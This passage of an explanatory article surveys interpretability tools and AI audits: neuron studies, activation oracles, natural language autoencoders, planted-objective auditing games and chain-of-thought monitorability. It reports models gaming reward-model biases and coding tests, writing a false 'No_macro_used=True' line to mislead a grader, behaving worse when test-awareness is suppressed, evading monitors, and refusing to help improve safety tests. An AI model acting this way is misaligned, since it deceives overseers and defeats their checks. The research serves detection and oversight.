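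Work from 2026 on curved features suggests another reason for the trouble. A model may represent the months of the year as points around a circle, with December next to January. An autoencoder can use only straight directions, so it covers the circle with several features, each active on a short arc. Researchers at Goodfire call this "tiling". Researchers might reasonably label one feature "late autumn" and another "early spring", but no single feature would show that the model had arranged the months in a circle.

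A larger autoencoder can cover the same circle with more, shorter arcs. If this is common, the number of features partly depends on the size of the autoencoder, and counts such as Anthropic's 30 million are a poor guide to how many concepts a model has.

### The argument that neurons were readable all along

Autoencoder research assumes that a model's own neurons are too tangled to study. Cammarata, who helped to establish that view, now argues that it was a mistake. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found the circuit in InceptionV1 that introduced superposition to the field. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit, and he knows of no other in print.

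According to *Media Monitor*, he also now thinks the neuron that responded to cats and cars detects a V shape that both share.

In place of superposition, he proposes "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops new functions during training that branch off from its earlier ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the fully trained neuron would think its functions were unrelated.

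Cammarata's best evidence against superposition comes from retraining InceptionV1 at sizes that differ by a factor of 300. If superposition were the rule, a network with too few neurons should use single neurons to represent unrelated things. Cammarata found instead that neurons in small networks covered broader categories. A small network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. This direct test counts against superposition, though only in an image model with an improved design.

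For language models, the essay relies on the audit of Qwen3-32B already described, in which 90% of neuron poles had one main job. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's range. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of weights, such as Kimi K3. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure. He attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, though the tools still make mistakes. For example, his tool looked only at earlier words, so it counted unrelated jobs for a *Titanic* neuron that was often just detecting that the next word was "boat". This kind of error makes neurons seem less readable than they are.

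The 90% figure also depends on what counts as one job, as Cammarata says. He warns against reading much into any single score, and included the number mainly because early readers felt lost without it. If "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job because one grew out of the other, few neurons will fail the test. The history explains how the two meanings came to share a neuron, but someone watching the neuron fire still has to work out which meaning it is responding to.

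Chris Potts of Stanford told MIT Technology Review that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems any easier. Goodfire published a technical companion on 10 November, which weakens the first criticism. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. For each token, they switched off the 92.2% of expert neurons with the weakest activations, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%.

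Tigges and colleagues had AI agents run experiments on individual neurons and write a short description of what each one does. Given only the description, another model could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom has anything to do with the neuron's subject. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off, which damaged the model's predictions, and replaced its output with values guessed from the description. Where the neuron fires strongly, this repaired 73% of the damage that a replacement could repair. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but most had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the rest.

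By the rough rule used earlier for autoencoders, a 2.9% rise in loss corresponds to a model trained on a little over half the compute. That is much better than a tenth or a hundredth, but it means the weak activations still contribute to the model's performance.

### Clean parts in growing numbers

In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested whether the result holds for other models. The reply took the 2.9% rise as a limit and measured the share of neurons each of 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within it. This share fell as models grew, which supports Goodfire. In Google's Gemma 3 family, it went from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest.

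But larger models have so many more neurons that the number needed still rose.

| Model family | Weights, smallest to largest model | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

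The biggest rises are in the families with the widest range of model sizes, and in all four families the number of neurons needed grew more slowly than the model. A person would still have to consider about 286,000 neurons to account for one token of the largest Gemma 3. Even with a perfect label for every neuron, the explanation would be too long to follow unless most of the labels could be left out or grouped.

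inneratom-ai also questions the 92.2%. Goodfire left one block of neurons untouched, the shared expert, which runs on every token. Counting that block, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with the 7.8% that the headline implies. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the model had already sorted the tokens before they reached each expert. The reply did not run that check on Goodfire's model, and its test of the 90% figure is still to come.

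Shone and Dunlap (2026) make a different case for studying neurons in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They argue that researchers used to look mainly at what makes a neuron fire, and should also look at what it adds to the residual stream. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron fires on seemingly unrelated questions about a password-cracking program and the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

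Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact is still interpretable even though it is spread across them.

Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry the results of every layer in a limited number of dimensions. She doesn't expect it in the neurons, where there is less need for compression and interference would make computation too noisy. If she is right, Cammarata can be correct about neurons while people who study the residual stream still need something like an autoencoder. Her argument is based partly on toy models, so it is a reasoned guess about large ones.

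Potts's second criticism is harder to answer. With readable neurons, researchers would no longer have to train a second network before they could begin, but they would still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of readable parts combine into one decision. The research organisation Transluce made some progress on this in November 2025, when it showed that circuits made of neurons can be small and still match the model's behaviour, at least for particular tasks.

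### From the laboratory to a deployed model

Studies of this kind can prove that a particular mechanism exists in a product that people use. Haiku was on sale when Anthropic's researchers found that it planned its rhymes, which nobody could have established by reading its poems. Such studies can also expose a false appearance of safety. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined open models that had been trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks, a process called "unlearning". Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a developer who looked only at the lower test scores would have wrongly concluded that it was gone.

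Simpler tools still tend to work better for routine monitoring. In the same work, neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as DeepMind had found with autoencoders. However, using the neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods and required no additional training.

Much of the recent evidence comes from open models. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the neuron results carry over to those companies' private designs, but thinks it reasonable to expect that some of the work will. InceptionV1 is a reason for caution, since ordinary changes to its design made an unreadable last layer readable, and a change that improves performance could as easily make a readable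 layer unreadable.

It is much harder to show that a mechanism is absent. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues say they cannot guarantee the same mechanisms operate outside the cases they studied. To know that a model never reasons about deceiving its users, a developer would need a result that holds for all prompts, including ones nobody has thought of. Even on the prompts researchers have examined, the error nodes and the autoencoder's remainder could contain such reasoning.

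Explaining a whole answer this way also takes too much labour. A 300-word answer takes about 400 runs of the model, one per token, and each graph explains a single run. At three hours a graph, the full set would take 1,200 hours, or about seven months of full-time work. At the reported success rate, roughly three in four of those graphs would be unsatisfying. Few people would want every token explained, and AI agents can now do some of the labelling, but someone still has to decide which tokens matter, usually before knowing what went wrong.

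## Tests of whether the tools find hidden problems

Explaining every token of an answer is impractical, but an auditor usually only needs to find out whether a model has a problem that doesn't show in its behaviour. To test a tool for this, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. They can plant a problem in a model and see whether investigators find it. They can also change a model's situation in a way that should alter its internal state, and check whether the tool's readings change as expected.

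### Probes

The simplest tool is the probe, the kind of classifier that beat sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful intent. To build one, researchers collect activations from texts they have labelled, such as honest and dishonest answers, and fit

*p* = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*)

Here *x* is the activation, *w* is a direction in activation space, *b* is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. The output *p* is the estimated probability that the property is present. A probe takes very little compute to run, and because it returns only a number, its output can't contain made-up details.

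But a probe needs labelled examples of one known problem, so it is little use to an auditor who doesn't yet know what to look for. It can also pick up something else that differs between the two sets of texts, such as their tone. Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain the information, and the model may not be using it.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them in English. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. They write a question after a row of placeholder tokens. At an early layer they add an activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h* at each placeholder, rescaled to match its length:

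*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The oracle learned from about a million examples. In most, it had to predict the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or questions about instructions the model had received.

One test used 20 models trained to play Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word but never says it. The oracle had not been trained on activations from a model with a secret, but it named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, it did at least as well as the best black-box method, which had the model continue a user's message beginning "The secret is". Karvonen and colleagues warn that the oracle often guesses, because it was not trained to express doubt.

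An oracle can also answer correctly without detecting anything about the model's thinking. Because it is trained to recover nearby text, it may reconstruct that text and then answer as any reader would, which researchers call text inversion. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, designed a test to rule this out. They gave a model maths problems, some missing a necessary fact, and collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that appeared in its working on both kinds of problem. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same verdict whether or not a fact was missing. It reported missing information 59% of the time when nothing was missing, and it never correctly identified a missing fact.

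The same researchers tested whether the oracle could detect when a model had changed its answer to please the user. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case where the model had done so gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case where it hadn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The oracle scored 0.60 and a probe scored 0.77, but they tested the probe on its own training data, which inflates its score.

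Nanda and Karvonen then both worked on an improved version, described in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026). The team trained the oracle on questions about what a model would write next, chosen so that the preceding text didn't give away the answer. With this and other changes, its score on a new benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where zero is chance. They also found that oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which can make them look useless when they aren't. On one test for flattery, the original oracle had an accuracy of 50% but an AUC of 0.83. This tendency explains some of the poor results, but not the 0.60, which was an AUC and so wasn't lowered by it.

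Repeated sampling helps too. On a secret-word task, 46.6% of the oracle's answers were correct. When Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers per case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed, accuracy rose to 94.3%, but only 19.4% of cases remained. After further training on specific tasks, the oracle consistently failed to beat a simple probe.

### Natural language autoencoders

A question can also prompt an oracle to make something up. If an investigator asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may just answer yes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which is not given a question.

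An NLA consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation in place of a token and writes a description of up to a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original activation. If *h* is the activation and *z* the description, training minimises the average of

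‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

where AR(*z*) is the reconstructor's attempt.

In each round of training, the verbalizer writes descriptions of a batch of activations, and the reconstructor converts them back into activations. Ordinary regression then adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning instead, because its output is a choice of words and can't be adjusted by small amounts. A description that leads to a smaller error earns a higher reward, and the verbalizer becomes more likely to write similar ones.

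The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 if its reconstruction is perfect. The paper's NLAs reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be true. If the verbalizer described every activation about tax law as a passage about penguins, and the reconstructor learned that "penguins" means tax law, the error would be as low as with a true description. In some early runs, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the reconstructions kept improving.

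To prevent this, the researchers first train both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which is asked to read a passage and guess what a language model would be thinking about at the end. During the later training, a penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far. The descriptions are therefore readable partly because the verbalizer first learned to imitate another model's guesses.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the descriptions contained a private code by paraphrasing them, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also tested whether the descriptions were connected to what the model did next. Claude Opus 4.6, like Haiku before it, planned to end its couplet about a carrot with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse,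 converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This made Opus rhyme with "mouse" or "house" only about half the time, and it sometimes produced odd lines.

The details are much less reliable. When the researchers compared descriptions with the text the model was reading, they found many false claims. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), an independent study, found that 64% of the Opus 4.6 NLA's claims about a text's theme were plausible, but only 28% of its claims about named people or things and 24% of its claims about finer details. Claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true, so Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. They can check claims about the text against the text itself, but they have no comparable check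 for claims about what the model is thinking.

The independent study tested the penguin problem by training two NLAs on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one starting from deliberately false summaries. The NLA that started from false summaries explained 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even in the normal NLA, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. In another, more encouraging experiment, Claude's summaries all ended with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, and training removed the sentence completely within 100 steps, presumably because it took up space without helping the reconstruction.

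The model and dataset were small, and the Opus NLA's claims were plausible far more often. But the Opus NLA also had a lower reconstruction score (0.61) than the study's own NLAs, so a good reconstruction score is no reason to believe a description.

### Games with a planted problem

In 2025, Anthropic's researchers ran a blind auditing game on a model with a hidden objective. They had trained the model on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases shared by reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because reward models supposedly scored such recipes highly. Three of four teams of human investigators uncovered the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

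That was good evidence that an audit can work, but earlier successes on this model depended on access to its training data. In a later version with AI agents as investigators, sparse autoencoders helped only if researchers had trained them on data that included the invented documents. The autoencoders may have worked mainly as a way to search for incriminating text. For a real model, the relevant data might be very rare or might not exist.

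Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with AI agents, using an NLA they had trained only on generic text. To win, an agent had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws in reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that agents with an NLA but no training data won 12% to 15% of the time, while agents without an NLA won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. Successful agents typically got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions that mentioned known reward-model biases.

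The NLA started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained traces of the documents. The researchers consider this fair because they would do the same when auditing a real product. But the result depended on which layer the NLA was trained on, and one trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models. Agents that could search only the part of the training data containing the invented documents found them almost immediately, and also having the NLA didn't help them further.

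AuditBench, from February 2026, covers many more problems but predates NLAs. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of the open model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a bias towards Russia's interests or a habit of inventing citations. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, then submitted ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

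| What the agent could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat with the model | 35.5% |
| Chat, and have it continue raw text with no chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, and have it write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, and supply the first words of its reply | 51.6% |
| Chat, and steer its activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, a helper model wrote a wide range of inputs for the agent. Without the helper, the same techniques were no better than chat. White-box tools raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but they made the agent slightly worse on average on the models with the most robust training against confession.

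Agents often failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Steering the models toward honesty misled the agents, because the models admitted to faults they didn't have. Agents may need more skill to use white-box tools well, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect better agents to narrow this gap.

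AuditBench tests whether investigators can find what a model does wrong, while the NLA game tested whether they could find the reason behind it. This difference may explain why the AuditBench results seem to favour just talking to the model, while the NLA results seem to favour looking inside it. NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found in the game, but they helped agents connect those behaviours to a common cause. The two studies also used different models and tools, so they don't settle which approach is better overall.

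Planted problems may also be easier to find than natural ones. Training on a narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a problem that emerged gradually from ordinary training might be more spread out. Researchers have tried to reduce this effect by mixing in ordinary conversations, which made up 90% of the training data for the Taboo models. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models trained on documents about their behaviour were easier to audit than models trained on examples of it, but nobody knows which kind a model with a real hidden problem would resemble.

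### Audits before release

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the first commercial model to undergo a detailed white-box audit for evaluation awareness, its recognition that it is being tested. Researchers compared features from different stages of its training, using scenarios meant to tempt it into misbehaviour. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" became more active in these scenarios as training went on. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less and in some cases behaved worse, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*.

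Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes two examples. In one, the model had to train a content filter and had access to real user data marked "DO NOT USE". It normally refused to use the data, but with the feature suppressed it used it while acknowledging that this violated the policy. In the other, the model managed a mine whose waste was poisoning nearby villages. It normally recognised a test and declined to take part, but with the feature suppressed it kept maximising production and treated the harm to the villagers' health as acceptable.

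This suggests that some of Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour in tests depended on recognising that it was being tested. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside group that tested the model, couldn't rule out that this partly explained its low rates of deception. Anthropic replied that the model never behaved worse when this recognition was suppressed than its predecessors, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1, and that suspecting a test might just remind the model of its principles. Suppressing a feature that represents suspicious content might also make a model less wary of wrongdoing in general.

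Anthropic also checked whether the features mattered when nobody was altering them. In 1,000 responses from an earlier version of the model, the features predicted misbehaviour better than chance, but only weakly. The awareness was real and could change what the model did, but it explained only a small part of the natural variation in its behaviour.

Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had recognised the scenarios so often, according to a passage of the model's system card that the software developer Simon Willison quotes.

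Researchers looked for suspicions that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, didn't write down. In one scenario, the model learns that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one run, it declined to blackmail the engineer and never mentioned a test, but the NLA produced the description "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

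Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then measured this across 16 sets of tests. They ran the NLA on 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness of a test if any description mentioned an evaluation. The share of such responses exceeded 5% on ten of the sets, and on seven of those the model had never expressed suspicion in words. It was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, but below 1% in ordinary user conversations.

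Nobody can observe what the model believed, so the researchers tried to change it. They steered the model towards or away from the idea of being tested, and the NLA readings rose and fell accordingly. They also rewrote the tests to look more realistic, and the readings stayed level or fell on all eleven sets, though several drops were small enough to be noise. This is good evidence that the NLA detects something related to suspicion, but the percentages aren't estimates of how often the model believed it was in a test. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA readings showed less awareness than the model had openly expressed, because they covered only 50 tokens of a response several thousand long and usually missed the relevant passage.

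Suppressing Opus 4.6's awareness that it might be in a test had modest effects, mainly making it more willing to help with misuse. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz discusses the possibility that the model recognises misuse partly by suspecting a test, in which case this suspicion would also protect against real misuse. He thinks this should be fairly easy to test.

The best result from the Opus 4.6 audit helped explain why early versions of the model sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. In one case a user wrote about drinking vodka at three in the morning, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared in the message. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The descriptions led them to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English with the answers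 left in the original language. They later found such data, so people could confirm the cause without trusting the NLA.

Another case shows why cross-checks matter. Opus ran a calculation with a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492, but reported the correct answer, 491, as the tool's output. Features related to deception suggested that it was lying. But an attribution graph described in Anthropic's system card pointed to a more innocent explanation. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question and drew on that result more strongly than on the tool's. The deception features became active only after it had given the answer, which suggests that it noticed the discrepancy too late.

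A more worrying case than the leaked answers described earlier involved Claude Mythos Preview. During training, the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its code. The NLA's descriptions presented this as a trick to mislead the grader, though the model had not written that it intended to mislead anyone. A careful reader of the code could have spotted the false statement without looking inside the model, so the NLA added only a motive.

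The researchers studied this kind of reasoning further in Opus 4.6. They asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually chose an even number without mentioning the reward. When they edited the NLA's descriptions to say that even numbers would be penalised, and steered the model accordingly, it chose odd numbers more often. This supports the idea that an NLA can detect unspoken reasoning about rewards. But the effect is fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the original behaviour through Claude's public interface.

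Newer models recognise tests more often. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguished tests from real use. Recognising tests had only modest effects on its behaviour.

### When an audit finds nothing

A developer about to release a model most wants to know that it has no hidden objective. Suppose there is a 10% chance that it has one, and that an audit would detect it 15% of the time, as the best NLA agents did, and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit would lower the chance only to about 8.6%. Ten independent clean audits would lower it to about 2%, but repeated audits with the same tool aren't independent because they share its blind spots.

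These blind spots can be hard to notice. In *When activation oracles learn not to read*, oracles failed to name a concept that a simple classifier could still recover from the oracles' own activations, and they were usually confident when they failed. A model may also contain information that it can't put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a hidden trigger for misbehavior, which a probe might detect but an NLA might miss.

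In the Opus 4.6 audit, the model refused to help make safety tests more realistic, saying that this would undermine the tests. Since the aim was to improve them, Anthropic's researchers wondered whether the model was hiding its real reason. They found no features for concealment or false excuses beyond those already active on the user's request, and concluded that the model probably did see the request as harmful. That conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is limited because sparse autoencoders don't capture everything in the activations.

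Computing requirements also limit how much an audit can cover. An NLA writes hundreds of tokens about each activation, so running it on every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. For longer transcripts, auditors have to choose which passages to examine, and if they find no problems, that result applies only to those passages.

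## Measurements of how much a model's written reasoning reveals

Auditors who read a model's chain of thought don't have to choose passages in this way, because the reasoning is already in words and a second model can read all of it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that one leading model typically reviews another's actions and the text it uses to plan them. OpenAI runs monitors of this kind whenever its GPT-6 Astra model uses tools, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The company says they use significant computing power, though running an NLA on every token would use far more.

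A monitor can sometimes spot a problem from an agent's actions alone, such as when the agent wipes a database. But if an agent does a safety experiment badly, its actions may look the same whether it lacked the skill or didn't try.

The architecture of ordinary language models also gives a reason to expect their written reasoning to contain something useful. Information passes through each layer once per run, so a model with 100 layers can do at most about 100 steps in sequence. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, but only from lower layers, so the chain of steps gets longer only when the model reads back a token it has written. A calculation that needs 1,000 steps in sequence therefore has to pass through written text at least nine times, which makes the chain of thought part of the computation on hard problems. If a problem is easy enough for the model to compute the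 answer before it writes anything, the text may have little to do with how it got there.

### Faithful text and useful text

A chain of thought is faithful if it states the real causes of what the model does, and monitorable if a reader can use it to detect what the model is doing. Suppose an agent has to get a program to pass its tests, and writes "this test is out of date, so I'll delete it". If the agent would have deleted any failing test, the stated reason is not the real one, but a monitor can still use the text to detect the planned deletion and step in. An agent could also record its real reasons in a shorthand that nobody else understands, which would be faithful but useless to a monitor.

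The best-known tests of faithfulness are the hint experiments in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, published in 2025 by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the options. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. After a correction for random changes of answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

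These models are now old, and the test was a hard one for written reasoning because a model can copy a hint with almost no computation, without needing to write about it. The results show that a chain of thought can leave out the factor that decided the answer, but they are weaker evidence about long tasks that a model can't do without writing.

Later in 2025, researchers from several AI laboratories took up this difference in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which called the readable chain of thought "a new and fragile opportunity". They treated faithfulness tests as an indirect measure of what a monitor needs, and asked for direct ones. They also worried that some kinds of training might make the text less informative, and that new designs might let models reason in activations instead of words. They were unsure how much monitorability would be enough for safety in any given use.

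*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, introduced an early measure in which a language model rates each chain of thought for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer). The leading models of the time scored high on difficult benchmarks. But a model that follows a hint and then writes a complete argument for the hinted answer would also score high, because a reader could reach the answer from the argument. Emmons and colleagues present their method as a check on models' default behaviour, to be used alongside tests of models that are trying to evade a monitor.

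### What OpenAI's monitors could tell

OpenAI's tests measure monitorability more directly. One model does a task, a monitor reads a record of it and answers a question about what the model did, and a grader supplies the correct answer. Some questions ask whether an added hint changed the model's answer, which turns the 2025 experiment into a test of the reader. Others ask which theorem a model used to solve a maths problem, or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score combines the true positive rate (TPR), the share of real cases the monitor detects, with the true negative rate (TNR), the share of innocent cases it clears:

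g-mean² = TPR × TNR

A monitor that flags everything has a TPR of 1 and a TNR of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25. One that detects 80% of real cases and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.72.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability from GPT-5.6 Sol to its successor, Astra. Sol served as the monitor. Its scores were lower for Astra at most lengths of reasoning, both when it read only the chain of thought and when it read the whole record. Its scores were higher for Astra when it read only actions and final answers. OpenAI published these averages as curves, so there is no single figure for the decline.

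Most of the decline comes from Astra writing less, and sometimes nothing. On three of the tasks, the gap largely closes when OpenAI compares long chains of thought of the same length. This is only partly reassuring, because customers choose a level of reasoning effort, not a length. At the medium setting, Astra writes much less than Sol and scores lower on almost every task. A model that needs fewer steps has less to write down, so a shorter chain of thought doesn't necessarily mean the model is hiding something, but it still gives the monitor less to read.

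On two other tasks, the gap remains even at long lengths. In one, OpenAI adds a patient's opinion to a health question. The opinion shifts Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gives a rationale that looks independent of the opinion, much as in the hint experiments. Someone who read only the reasoning would miss this influence, even when the final answer acknowledges it. Oddly, Astra's final answers acknowledge the opinion more often than Sol's do.

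A model's choice of words also affects how much its reasoning reveals. On coding tasks with an impossible requirement, Sol tends to write that it is bypassing the constraint, while Astra often describes the same workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't think this is necessarily deliberate. At longer lengths on these tasks, Sol scored slightly worse than Astra because the monitor wrongly flagged some of its innocent reasoning, which mentioned temporary hacks that Sol later reversed. A better monitor could therefore raise the score without any change in the model.

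### More thinking before the first word

Before Astra's release, AISI measured how much it could do without written reasoning on problems from mathematics competitions. Its time horizon on these problems was 30.9 minutes of human work, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. AISI warns that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the figure. OpenAI has no current plans to let customers turn off Astra's reasoning. Even with reasoning on, though, a model that can do half an hour of human work without writing out its reasoning may leave no trace of a task that size in the text a monitor reads.

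This trend may be hard to avoid. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models with lower perplexity after the first stage of training do better when they answer without written reasoning. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and calls for every leading company to publish its own figures. Developers can reliably lower perplexity by spending more on that first stage. If the relationship holds, the spending that makes models more capable also makes their written reasoning less necessary.

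OpenAI also found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text. Reports that Astra uses "recurrent depth" have attracted attention for this reason. In this design, also called a looped transformer, activations pass through the same layers several times before the model produces a token. With five loops, the 100-layer model described earlier could do 500 steps before writing, and the 1,000-step calculation would have to pass through text only once instead of nine times. The other intermediate results would exist only as activations, so a monitor that reads text would miss them.

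The claim about Astra comes from the news outlet The Information, and draganover qualifies it with "reportedly". The system card's account of Astra's data and training doesn't describe the architecture. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but this leaves open whether they contributed to its ability to work without written reasoning.

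A model's control over its written reasoning is a separate problem, because text that a model can shape at will is weaker evidence of what it is thinking. OpenAI measures this control by giving models benchmark questions with instructions on how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In March 2026, the company published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Six months later, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. In one example, Astra alternated capital and lowercase letters throughout a physics calculation and got the right answer. Astra sometimes succeeded when OpenAI instructed it to evade its monitors, though apparently not on tasks it could do only by reasoning in writing.

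OpenAI is still investigating why Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning. The company is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. AISI also found that Astra's reasoning was more compressed than Sol's and contained more unclear phrases, but was still generally understandable.

People outside OpenAI usually get a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original, and in AISI's tests, up to 80% of the summaries were missing during long simulated cyberattacks. OpenAI could presumably fix this much more easily than the other obstacles.

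### Thoughts that never reach the page

In *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to find reasoning that a model could put into words but doesn't. They compare it to human thought, where people can describe a deliberate plan to go shopping but not the processing that adjusts their posture as they read. Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain has a "global workspace", which makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning while the rest runs automatically. The researchers looked for something with the same function in a language model.

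For each token *w* in the model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in an activation *x* would affect the model's score for producing *w*, and averaged this over many texts:

*v*_w = average of ∂(score of *w*)/∂*x*

This gives each token a direction in activation space, and moving an activation along that direction makes the model more likely to write that token. The researchers then approximated each activation as a sum of a few of these directions. This is similar to what a sparse autoencoder does, except that each direction is already labelled with a token.

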